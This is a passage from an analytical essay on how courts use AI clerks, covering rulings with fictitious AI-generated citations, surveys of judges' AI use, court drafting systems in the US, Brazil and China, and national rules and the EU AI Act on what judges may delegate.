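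The justices themselves raised the problem with the citations at oral argument. Leslie first said that someone had revised her order and that she did not believe her version had contained the citations, but she later admitted in an affidavit that her AI software had generated them. The court suspended her from appearing before it for six months and sent the case back for a new order, which neither side's lawyers may write. This keeps a biased lawyer from writing the order, but the judge could still have a clerk or an AI system write it, then sign it just as quickly.

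### Two cases from Quebec

In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award by the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties choose in place of a court. Jeanniot had ruled that the claimants, who wanted $1.225 million in back payments for residential care, had complained too late. According to Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), every case and commentary he cited in support of this ruling was fictitious.

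Sheehan could not overturn the award for an error of law alone, so the outcome depended on whether Jeanniot had decided the case himself. Sookman (2026) explains that Sheehan relied on the maxim that whoever decides must hear, the same principle as in the first *Morgan* case. The parties had chosen Jeanniot for his expertise and were entitled to his own decision. According to *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026), Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The parties must now choose a new arbitrator and start again.

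In a reader comment on Droit-inc's website, someone posting under Jeanniot's name claims to have written the whole award himself after hearing the case, with the reasoning complete before any references were added. Nobody appears to have verified the comment, and Jeanniot would have an obvious motive to write it. The claim also fits poorly with Sheehan's view that the fictitious sources were at the heart of the reasoning. But if the claim is true, Sheehan annulled an award for delegation when the arbitrator had made the decision himself. Invented references prove that someone failed to check them, but they are weaker evidence of who chose the result.

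Much less is certain about the other Quebec case, a commercial fraud judgment for more than $120 million that La Presse reported on in March 2026. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that don't exist, according to National's *Where's the source for this?*. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved or identified who wrote the disputed passages. La Presse's report still added to the urgency behind guidelines that Quebec's courts later adopted, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*.

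### What case reports and text detectors miss

Readers discovered all these failures from something visible in the text, such as a missing case, an unknown witness or a chatbot's leftover line. Nobody discovered one by noticing that an AI system had led a judge to the wrong result. If the draft from Wingate's clerk had named only real people and quoted accurately, the state's lawyers could still have disagreed with the order, but they would have had no reason to ask who wrote it.

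A larger collection of cases shows the same imbalance. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that by early November 2026 a database held 284 Canadian decisions mentioning misuse of AI, 230 of which involved citations to non-existent decisions. Most concern filings by people without lawyers, not rulings by judges. The proportion involving non-existent decisions is weak evidence of how often AI makes other kinds of mistakes, since those are much harder to prove.

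Software that tries to recognise AI-written text works better on large collections than on single documents, which limits its value for finding hidden cases. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes earlier research which estimated that a language model had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in AI conferences' peer reviews. The researchers didn't need to know which reviews contained the modified text.

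Suppose AI wrote 200 of a court's 1,000 rulings, and a detector flags 80% of AI-written rulings and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. It will flag about 160 AI-written rulings and 40 human-written ones. Someone who knows both error rates can work backwards from those 200 flags to the correct share of 20%. But one in five flagged rulings would have been written by a human judge, and the detector would miss 40 that AI wrote.

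AI detectors' error rates on legal writing are hard to establish. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard phrases, which gives a detector less evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same legal complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers got more stable estimates by comparing new complaints with filings known to contain AI-invented cases and with filings written before ChatGPT. This method seems sensible for measuring a trend, but it may miss careful users whose text doesn't resemble the careless filings. Another limit is that they studied complaints, and judges may write differently from litigants.

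Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show whether the judge or the AI decided the case. It would flag a ruling that Rodriguez had decided himself before asking for a draft, but not an opinion that a judge typed herself after reading an AI memo on which side should win.

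## How common AI clerks are

Case reports and text detectors can't show how many judges use AI, so researchers have begun asking the judges. In WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026), Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, said she and her colleagues asked judges because everyone was discussing generative AI in the abstract, without much data on judges' own use. The data is still thin. Michael Navin, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told Wu that adoption is "real, but it's early".

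### What US federal judges report

The best survey so far is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna et al., 2026), which covers US federal judges. In early December 2025, the researchers emailed a five-minute questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges they had identified. When the survey closed on 19 December, 112 judges (22.3%) had replied. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who drafts some rulings with AI, is a co-author, but he saw only anonymised answers.

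The questionnaire listed 12 products, including ChatGPT and the AI features of the legal database Westlaw. About 61.6% of the judges had used at least one of them in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most popular (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

Of the judges, 110 answered a separate question about what they used AI for. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

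| Judge's own use of AI | Share | Judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |
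| "I don't use AI in my work" | 50.9% | 56 |

At the end of 2025, few of these judges used an AI clerk to write their rulings. Many more used one to find the relevant law, at least occasionally. Only five said that AI informs their decisions, while 33 use it for legal research. A judge who asks which precedents control a case presumably lets the answer inform her decision, so most of the 33 must have read the option about informing decisions more narrowly, perhaps as asking the software who should win.

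The judges' answers about whether they use AI were also inconsistent. Of the 56 who said they don't use it in their work, 15 had reported using one of the listed products, including three who did so weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges answered by mistake or use AI too rarely to count it. Some may also think of Westlaw as a database rather than as AI. One judge uses no AI tools but receives research from a spouse who does. Judges' reports of how much AI influences them deserve even more caution than their reports of whether they use it.

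### The judges who didn't reply

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of 9 percentage points for the whole sample. That accounts for chance in which judges were sampled, but not for differences between the 112 who replied and the 390 who didn't. The share of all 502 judges who had ever used AI at work could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 had, to 91%, if all of them had.

The true share of judges who use AI is probably far from either extreme, but it is hard to tell whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to respond. Others may have kept quiet about using it, since fake citations from Judge Neals's and Judge Wingate's chambers had embarrassed the courts earlier that year. Differences in response rates between courts matter less. Bankruptcy judges responded most often (33.7%), but weighting each type of judge by its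 actual numbers raises the share of users only from 62% to about 63%.

News reports tend to omit this uncertainty. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) says the survey shows that more than half of federal judges are at least experimenting with AI. That is only true if the judges who replied resemble the rest.

The survey is least informative about appeals judges, whose work is closest to that of the hypothetical mixed court. Only six of the 51 in the sample replied. The figures for the other courts imply that all six had used a listed product, but if the 45 who didn't reply had never used one, the share in the sample would be 12%. Six replies would be too few for a precise estimate even if those judges were typical. If three of the six had given the same answer to a question, the margin of error would be 39.4 points either way, so the true share could be anywhere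 from about 11% to 89%.

### Rules, training and worries about skill

About 40% of the judges surveyed said that others in their chambers use AI for legal research, and 45% said that nobody else there uses AI at all. These answers probably understate AI use, because a judge may not know what a clerk does on his own laptop, and a few respondents said they weren't sure.

One in three judges permits AI in chambers (25.9%) or permits and encourages it (7.4%). Another 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. These policies overlap in practice. One judge who encourages AI bans it from generating the content of orders, while another who prohibits it lets clerks do legal research with Westlaw's AI. Whatever they call their policy, many of these judges seem to accept AI for research but not for writing. AI can therefore still determine which precedents a judge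 sees, even if it writes none of the order.

Judges' training in AI is patchy. Of the federal judges, 45.5% said their court administration had offered none and 15.7% weren't sure, though about three-quarters of those who were offered it attended. Law360 reports that, as of June 2026, the National Center for State Courts knew of no state system that requires judges to take AI training, although a few California county courts do. Rodriguez, Scott Schlegel and a Colorado magistrate judge founded a group for judges to train one another, and about 350 judges have joined.

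The judges were almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI's potential. They constantly brought up fake cases in their comments, but several were more worried about their own abilities. One feared "a sea change of atrophying judicial skills" if AI replaces legal research and analysis. Another, married to a teacher, noted that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030. A third said courts should embrace AI if the goal is to replace judges, but that otherwise judges and clerks need to do research regularly to keep thinking critically.

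One judge already worries that editing human assistants' work means missing nuances the judge would have noticed by doing the work personally, and expects AI to multiply the risk. More accurate software would only partly address this, since the judge could still miss a nuance in a draft without errors.

### Surveys of other judges

*Judicial use of generative AI*, a National Center for State Courts study that Cyphert co-wrote, summarises hour-long interviews with 13 judges in ten states, held in October and November 2025. All 13 used generative AI, but this doesn't show how common AI use is among judges, because the researchers had picked them as early adopters. All 13 also insisted that judges must remain "the deciders".

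Some judges draft opinions with AI, but only after deciding the case on their own, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Several treat it like an intern and give it only questions whose general answer they already know. Several don't use it for legal research at all, because checking its results took up the time it saved.

This is odd, since legal research is the most common use among the federal judges. The early adopters may have been thinking of general chatbots and the federal judges of Westlaw, which would explain the difference. A more worrying explanation is that some judges save time on research because they check less.

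A broader 2025 survey covered judges and staff in state, county and municipal courts. Thomson Reuters (2025) reports that 17% said their court was using generative AI and nearly half said they didn't have enough time to get their work done. Warren (2025) adds that some courts allow no AI and that 55% of respondents expected AI to have a high or transformative effect on their work. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI to courts, so it has an interest in describing them as overworked and behind. The 17% isn't comparable with the federal survey's 61.6%, because an individual judge can use ChatGPT in a court that has never adopted it.

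South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed 360 judges in October 2026 about fake precedents in court filings, not about the judges' own use of AI. The Korea Times' *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* reports that 196 judges, or 80.7%, had seen nonexistent precedents cited. Those numbers imply that the percentage is of about 243 judges, not 360.

The same article states that 164 judges "themselves have cited false precedents". This is probably a mistranslation. The next figure is for judges who had seen parties' lawyers cite false material, so the 164 judges are more likely to have seen parties without lawyers do so than to have done so themselves.

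### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Michigan

Surveys of individual judges miss part of the change, because some courts now buy AI clerks for their judges. One seller, Learned Hand, says trial courts in ten states use its software.

In March 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave AI clerk software to half a dozen civil judges. The pilot runs into early 2027 and costs a little over $300,000, according to the Los Angeles Times. The software mainly reviews and summarises civil motions, such as requests to decide a case without a trial or to approve a class-action settlement. It can also draft a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that a California judge may release before the hearing so that the parties can argue about it. The contract allows limited use later on some applications from people convicted of crimes.

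Unlike a bench memo kept in chambers, a tentative ruling lets the losing side contest the draft before it becomes final. But the parties may not know that software wrote the draft. State rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but they don't have to disclose it.

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, accepts that AI could save judges time on motions that repeatedly cite the same cases. But he objects to letting it generate rulings, because he expects an AI draft to sway a judge who hasn't yet analysed the law. He thinks human clerks' drafts already have this effect.

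The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring, said that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with summaries, research and drafting, and that such help doesn't supplant the judge's independent role. Oftring was defending the pilot in general, not replying directly to Hochman, and his point doesn't really answer Hochman's objection, which starts from the influence that human clerks already have.

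Court officials also say that judges must review and edit each draft before adopting it. That is a better answer, but it doesn't address Hochman's worry about what the judge thought before she read the draft. A judge could also comply by changing one word. Requiring her to record a provisional result before opening the draft would address his objection more directly.

The Michigan Supreme Court has used the same software at an earlier stage since the summer of 2025, to help review applications for permission to appeal in both civil and criminal cases. In its press release announcing the contract, Learned Hand (2025) says the court first ran a pilot that compared the software with the court's own work on past cases. The contract covers the court's staff, so the advice a justice receives from a human assistant about an application may already reflect the software's output.

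A mistake at this stage is hard to notice, as it is in the US Supreme Court's cert pool. If the software misses the one good argument in a prisoner's application and the court refuses to hear him, there may be no hearing where anyone can point out the mistake.

### Drafting systems in Brazil and China

Courts elsewhere have gone further. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article that shares its name with the Pakistani court assistant, compares Brazil, China and the United States. Isabela Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped write her country's rules on judicial AI, so she knows its system firsthand but isn't a neutral observer.

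Brazil's caseload explains the demand for AI clerks. According to official statistics, the country had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and an average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day. If she spent an eight-hour day only on these rulings, she would have 56 minutes for each. She has less because she also rules on motions and evidence. In the economic model of judges and clerks, a workload like this makes a judge study fewer cases herself.

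Several Brazilian courts have built their own drafting systems. Judges in Rio de Janeiro's state court can ask ASSIS for a summary or a draft decision based on the case file and earlier rulings. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, has Logos, which assesses cases and helps prepare draft rulings, especially in repetitive disputes. ChatJT helps labour judges write rulings that follow precedent. The Supreme Court uses MARIA more narrowly, to write summaries and headnotes for the justices' opinions.

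Ferrari and colleagues do not say how many rulings began as AI drafts. The nearest official figure concerns Athos, an older system that groups appeals raising similar questions. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice used it for 40% of the recurring legal questions it formally recognised in 2020 and 2021. Grouping appeals is not drafting, though it can matter a great deal because one decision may then settle thousands of them. Many Brazilian judges also use ChatGPT and similar products through personal subscriptions, which an official count of court systems would miss.

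The article's details on China are less certain because they come from other people's research and public documents. China has about 30 times as many cases as in 1978 but only three times as many judges. Since 2015 its courts have introduced software that finds earlier cases of the same type, analyses their outcomes and drafts judgments. In Hangzhou, a system called Xiao Zhi 3.0 summarises disputes, evaluates evidence and drafts documents, and in one well-publicised case it helped a court finish in under 30 minutes.

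China's Supreme People's Court introduced a national model, FaXin, in 2024. Officials say it draws on 320 million documents, but that figure doesn't show how many judges use it. Publicity about such systems may be overstated. Studies of Shanghai's System 206, which checks evidence in criminal cases, found that courts used it mostly in simple, high-volume cases and that it hadn't fully achieved what was promised.

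| System | Court | When it enters the case | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned Hand | Michigan Supreme Court | Before the court agrees to hear an appeal | Help with reviewing the application |
| Learned Hand | Los Angeles civil courts | Before the judge rules on a motion | Summary and draft tentative ruling |
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro state court | When the judge asks for help | Summary and draft decision |
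| Logos | Brazil's Superior Court of Justice | While the court prepares its ruling | Case assessment and draft ruling |
| MARIA | Brazil's Supreme Court | After there is an opinion to summarise | Draft summary and headnote |
| Xiao Zhi 3.0 | Hangzhou courts | From the filings to the judgment | Summary, view of the evidence and drafts |
| FaXin | Courts across China | Before and after the judge decides | Recommendation, and an alert if she departs from it |

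MARIA probably poses the least risk to a judge's real authority, because she decides the case before it starts work. FaXin poses the most. It alerts a supervisor if a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and a record of her actions feeds into her performance review. This discourages disagreement, much as Nevada's plan for benefit appeals would, except that in China the judge's own career is at stake. Ferrari and colleagues also warn that AI-influenced judgments become training data for later systems, which makes agreement between the judge and the software weaker evidence that either is right.

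### How often judges depart from the software

The surveys and lists of installed systems don't show how often judges reject what their AI clerks propose. If the Los Angeles court reported that its judges had used Learned Hand on 1,000 motions, that figure wouldn't show whether they had changed the proposed result in 200 of them or in none. Counting edits wouldn't help, because the judges have to edit every draft.

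Even a reliable count of rejected drafts wouldn't be enough to show whether judges defer to AI clerks, because rare disagreement doesn't prove deference, as the surveys of German lay judges showed. Researchers would also need to know what the judge thought before she saw the draft.

Suppose a judge notes her provisional result in 100 motions before reading the software's drafts, and the drafts propose the opposite result in 20. She has clearly kept control if she stays with her own result in 18 of those 20, but if she does so in only three, the software has changed the outcome in 17. Some of those changes might be improvements, since a draft can cite a case she had missed, so a fair test would also have independent lawyers assess which result was right.

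Courts could already collect part of this evidence. Michigan's pilot compared the software's work with work the court had done without it, which might show how often the two agree when the software can't influence anyone. Wu reports that a Florida court is testing AI tools on old cases as well as active ones. That court could make the same comparison. If the mix of cases stayed about the same but agreement rose sharply once judges and staff could see the software's output, that would suggest the output was changing their minds.

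China's courts may have the most complete records of judges disagreeing with AI, because FaXin is supposed to issue an alert each time a judge departs from its recommendation. But judges who know that an alert could hurt their performance reviews have a reason to avoid one, so the number of alerts would understate how often they privately disagreed.

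## Official rules on what judges may delegate to AI

In China, a judge who departs from the software's recommendation triggers an alert. Most other courts that have issued rules worry instead that judges will follow the software too easily. Nearly all of them require the judge to decide the outcome, but they disagree about whether judges may delegate the research, summaries and drafting that come before it. A judge allowed to delegate all of that work can decide the outcome, as the rules require, and still have little real authority.

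The table compares the latest versions of seven texts. The US federal entries come from a letter that summarises the guidance, because the courts haven't published the guidance itself.

| Text | Research | Summaries | Evaluating evidence | Choosing the result | Drafting reasons | Disclosure | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England and Wales, guidance of October 2025 and statement of October 2026 | Advised against, except as a reminder | Allowed | AI must not displace the judge | AI must not determine it | AI must not displace the judge's reasoning | Not generally required | Every output |
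| US federal courts, July 2025 | Extreme caution on novel questions | Not in the public summary | Not in the public summary | Warning against delegating it | Not in the public summary | Judge should consider it | Every output |
| California, Standard 10.80, September 2025 | No specific limit | No specific limit | No specific limit | No specific limit | No specific limit | Judge should consider it | Reasonable steps |
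| Quebec, August 2026 | Only within documents the judge supplies | Purely descriptive ones | Advised against | Advised against | Advised against | No duty | Everything, against the source |
| Kerala, July 2025 | Approved tools | Approved tools | Banned for findings | Banned | Banned for orders and judgments | Internal record | Every result |
| Brazil, March 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed as a high-risk use | Never without the judge's review | Allowed on the judge's instructions | Optional, with an internal log | Judge must review |
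| Colombia, August 2024 | Allowed as support | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned | Required | Required |

### Research and summaries

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists legal research among the tasks "not recommended" for AI. It calls AI a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify independently, but accepts it as a reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct. Sir Colin Birss used ChatGPT in this second way in 2023.

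Morocco, by contrast, lets judges use commercial AI tools to search for laws and precedents if they check each one against official sources, under a circular of 30 November 2026 reported in iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules*. The circular also warns of "intellectual or technological dependence". Checking citations doesn't prevent this, because a judge who verifies only the cases her AI clerk found still relies on it not to have missed any.

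England's guidance allows judges to use AI summaries, but they "must always read the underlying documents". A judge who obeyed this would know which exhibit the summary left out. But she would save little time. In the imagined dispute over computing time, she would have to read all 14,000 pages as well as the summary. The guidance doesn't require her to record what she read, so her compliance depends on her conscience when she is most tempted to skip the reading.

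Quebec's courts tried to define a safe summary by separating two kinds of selection. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which four chief judges signed on 31 August 2026, allows AI to help with descriptive selection. This means reproducing what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so that the judge can check it at the source. Only the judge may do normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

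The distinction works for a list of dates, and Quebec allows AI to build a chronology only from facts the judge has already picked out. The distinction is much harder to apply to a summary, because anyone who reduces two days of testimony to a page has to decide what matters. The guidelines partly make up for this by requiring judges to check the output against their notes, the recording or the transcript.

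### The result and the reasons for it

England's guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This reason will no longer hold if the chatbots improve, and it may not apply to other products. The justice minister told Parliament that judges there already have secure versions of Microsoft Copilot (Sackman, 2025, *Courts*).

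The judiciary's newer statement, dated 9 October 2026, gives a more durable reason. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that under the statement, AI must not determine the outcome or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. This limit makes sense even when the AI clerk is good, because excellent software could displace a judge's reasoning as thoroughly as poor software. But Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is mainly a guide for the senior judges and officials who decide which tools to adopt, and it doesn't explain how a judge could tell that a draft had displaced her reasoning.

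Quebec's guidelines are the strictest about the reasons for a judgment. They advise against using AI for legal reasoning, evaluating evidence or drafting any part of the analysis, and they don't let a judge use it even to polish the language of a draft judgment. They also cover any use that has the effect of determining the outcome, whatever the judge intended. Effect is the right test, but a judge can't easily tell how AI has affected her own decision.

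The Quebec guidelines are only partly a ban, although news reports have described them as one. The courts' press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls them recommendations, and the list of excluded tasks is headed "not recommended". Other passages are firmer, including one that forbids judges to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, but the text sets no penalty.

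Brazil allows judges to draft with AI, which Quebec advises against. The National Council of Justice, which oversees most of Brazil's courts, issued Resolution 615 in March 2025. It treats AI drafting as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, especially on the merits, and finalises the text. Software that evaluates evidence, or itself concludes how the law applies to particular facts, counts as high-risk and needs closer auditing and monitoring. The resolution roughly follows Volokh's distinction between software that writes up the judge's decision and software that proposes one. But the same program can do both, depending on what the judge types, and a judge who closes more than 2,000 cases a year may not always enter her own conclusion before asking for a draft.

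Kerala's High Court issued a stricter policy for the Indian state's district courts in July 2025. The policy, which covers clerks and interns as well as judges, prohibits using AI to arrive at findings, relief, an order or a judgment under any circumstances. A breach can lead to disciplinary action. *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that India's Supreme Court has proposed a similar prohibition in draft regulations.

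In judgment T-323 of 2024, on the Padilla case, Colombia's Constitutional Court set general limits on judges' use of AI. It accepted AI for administrative work and for correcting or condensing text, but not for interpreting facts or evidence or for resolving cases. The Supreme Court of Pakistan took a similar position in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* (2025). It welcomed AI as an aid to research and drafting, said AI must not replace a judge's reasoning, and called for national guidelines on the details.

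Other countries are still writing their rules. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that South Africa's draft policy was still unfinished in October 2026, although Judge Ingrid Opperman had already distinguished "AI as an assistant" from "AI as a decision-maker or verifier of last instance". UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals offer drafters 15 principles, including human oversight and auditability, but UNESCO can't require courts to follow them.

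A mixed court couldn't adopt these texts unchanged. Quebec's preamble ends by stating that judging is an exclusively human act, which would exclude digital judges as well as AI clerks. Legislators who put digital minds on the bench would have to explain how a digital judge differs from an AI clerk, even if both run on the same model. They would also need a rule that specifically protects the human judge, because "no AI may decide the case" could no longer apply to the whole court.

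### American rules that stop short of judging

California has a binding rule and a softer standard, both effective from 1 September 2025. Rule 10.430 requires every court that doesn't prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025. Hill's *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (2025) explained to the state's Judicial Council that the rule covers staff use for any purpose, but judges' use only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. Standard 10.80 covers judges' use within that role, and Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State’s Generative AI Use* (2025) describes it as a set of guidelines.

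Somewhat oddly, a judge who asks an AI tool which side should win has only guidelines to follow, while a research attorney who asks the same question is presumably court staff and has to follow a mandatory policy.

The disclosure rule is also easy to satisfy. The Judicial Council of California (2025) requires a label when the final version of a work for the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs", so changing one word of the draft arguably removes the requirement. In their adjudicative role, judges need only "consider whether to disclose" their use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says*.

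Under New York's October 2025 policy, approval of an AI product that a court has bought means the product is safe to use, but not that it suits a particular task, Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* reports. The policy also requires all judges and employees to take an initial training course.

The US federal courts sent interim guidance to their judges on 31 July 2025. The public knows its contents mainly because Senator Grassley asked about the withdrawn rulings from two judges' chambers. In reply, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) wrote that the guidance "cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI", including deciding cases. It says judges should verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose its use and to whom. It also encourages each court to consider defining which tasks its approved tools may be used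 for, so a judge's limits could depend on her court.

No successor to the interim guidance had appeared by September 2026. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the courts' AI task force, said then that more work might follow within a year, according to Тітаренко, citing Reuters. His 24-member group had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, one of which was the interim guidance.

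### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. Annex III lists uses that make a system "high-risk" and therefore subject to duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. An AI clerk that reads the file and recommends a result closely fits that description.

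Under Recital 61, which explains why courts are included, AI may support judges' decision-making, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. Recital 61 excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published judgments. It doesn't define "human-driven", so a judge who reads a finished draft and signs it could claim to meet the standard.

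Article 6(3) then exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. It lists four situations in which this applies:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed, for example by polishing the language.
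- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies.

The exemption for preparatory tasks is the awkward one, because almost everything a law clerk does is preparatory in the ordinary sense, including writing bench memos. The Act's own examples, which include indexing, searching and translating files, seem harmless. But a vendor could sell one product that only summarises the record and another that only lists relevant precedents, and call both preparatory, even though a judge who uses them together sees the case entirely through the vendor's software.

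The better reading is probably that neither product is exempt if what it selects can materially influence the ruling. Otherwise the exemption would cover much of the legal research that point 8(a) expressly includes. But the supplier is the first to assess whether its product is exempt, and it must document that assessment and show it to the authorities if they ask.

Whether point 8(a) covers an AI system depends on what the supplier intends it to be used for. It may therefore not cover a general chatbot used by a judge, unless the authorities treat the court as having given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Many of the documented cases of judges using AI involved general chatbots.

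Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions.

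This is more specific than most judicial guidance, but a judge can be fully aware of automation bias and still defer to the software. A warning on the screen might satisfy part of Article 14 without changing any rulings. The same article is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. No comparable rule applies to an AI clerk's recommendation about who should win a lawsuit.

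None of these high-risk duties applies to court systems yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### "The judge remains responsible"

Most of these texts hold judges responsible for their work even when they use AI. In England the judge "remains fully accountable", and in Quebec she can't blame any error on the tool. After using ChatGPT, Birss said, according to Legal Cheek, "I'm taking full personal responsibility for what I put in my judgment".

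The formula is useful because a losing party knows whose decision to appeal, and the court can't answer a complaint by blaming its AI supplier. It also keeps formal authority with the judge.

But this responsibility applies equally to every judge, however she works. In the earlier worked example, the judge with the weak clerk decides 82% of her cases herself, and the judge with the strong clerk decides 7%. Both are fully responsible for all their rulings, so the rule can't show which of them has real authority.

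Requiring the judge to "review, verify and approve" every output protects less than it seems to, since an accurate draft can still favour the wrong side. In ITWeb's report, South African commentator Arthur Goldstuck suggests the better test of checking what the AI left out and what it assumed. That takes much longer, because the judge has to know the record and the law well enough to notice what is missing.

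A defender of the formula could reply that blame changes behaviour, since a judge who expects to answer for mistakes will study harder. The economic model can include this. Suppose blame costs the judge P whenever someone exposes a clerk's recommendation that she shouldn't have adopted, and the chance of exposure is d. The clerk makes such a recommendation in a share e(1 − α) of cases, so the rule for her effort becomes:

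g'(E) = B(1 − αe) + e(1 − α)dP

With the strong clerk and B still 1, the right-hand side is 0.069 + 0.049dP. If an exposed mistake is twice as bad for her as a good ruling is valuable, P = 2. She then decides about 17% of cases herself if outsiders expose every mistake (d = 1), up from 7%, and about 8% if they expose one in ten (d = 0.1). These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern makes sense. Blame has the most effect when the clerk is often wrong and its mistakes are easy to see, and little effect when mistakes are rare and look like ordinary judgment.

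Fear of blame may also lead a judge to put her effort in the wrong place. A sensible judge checks the citations first, because anyone can expose a fictitious case but few people can prove that reading the whole file would have changed her ruling. Judges generally can't be sued for their rulings, and the last *Morgan* decision protects them from questions about their reasoning, so "full responsibility" mostly means reversal on appeal, embarrassment or, occasionally, discipline.

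English proposals for witnesses are more demanding. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that AI influences a statement if it affects which facts a person selects, even if it writes none of the text. So checking the finished statement for obvious errors wouldn't settle whether AI had shaped it.

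Judges' own use of AI was outside the Council's remit, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). It is fair to treat witnesses differently, because a witness is supposed to report her own memory, while a judge may properly take ideas from lawyers, colleagues and clerks, and so could hardly swear that nothing had influenced her. But judicial guidance would still benefit from the distinction between generating and influencing, because most of it concentrates on whether the output is accurate.

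### Requirements that someone could check

A few texts go beyond assigning responsibility and require evidence of how judges use AI. Kerala's courts must keep a detailed record of every use, including the tool and the method of verifying the result. An inspector could learn from this record that a judge had consulted an AI tool in 300 cases, but would learn very little else if every entry gave "read by judge" as the verification.

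In Brazil, a judge may choose whether to mention in her ruling that generative AI helped her draft it, but the court's internal system must log the use automatically, so the record doesn't depend on her remembering to make it. The logs are kept for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. They could show how many rulings began as drafts from the courts' own systems, but not whether the judge had decided the outcome before the draft was generated.

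In Colombia, T-323 requires judges to disclose that they used AI, how much they used it, and where its results appear in the ruling. A party can then challenge those passages. England's guidance, by contrast, doesn't generally require judges to describe their preparatory work.

The EU will eventually require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. It will also give people affected by a decision based on such a system's output a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. No court has yet had to reconcile that right with the secrecy of judges' deliberations.

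Only an appendix to Quebec's guidelines addresses whether a judge analyzes a case before or after consulting AI. Its checklist includes a step on "cognitive anchoring and independence", where the judge answers whether she formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as the starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier work. Under the checklist, a judge who answers no should abstain.

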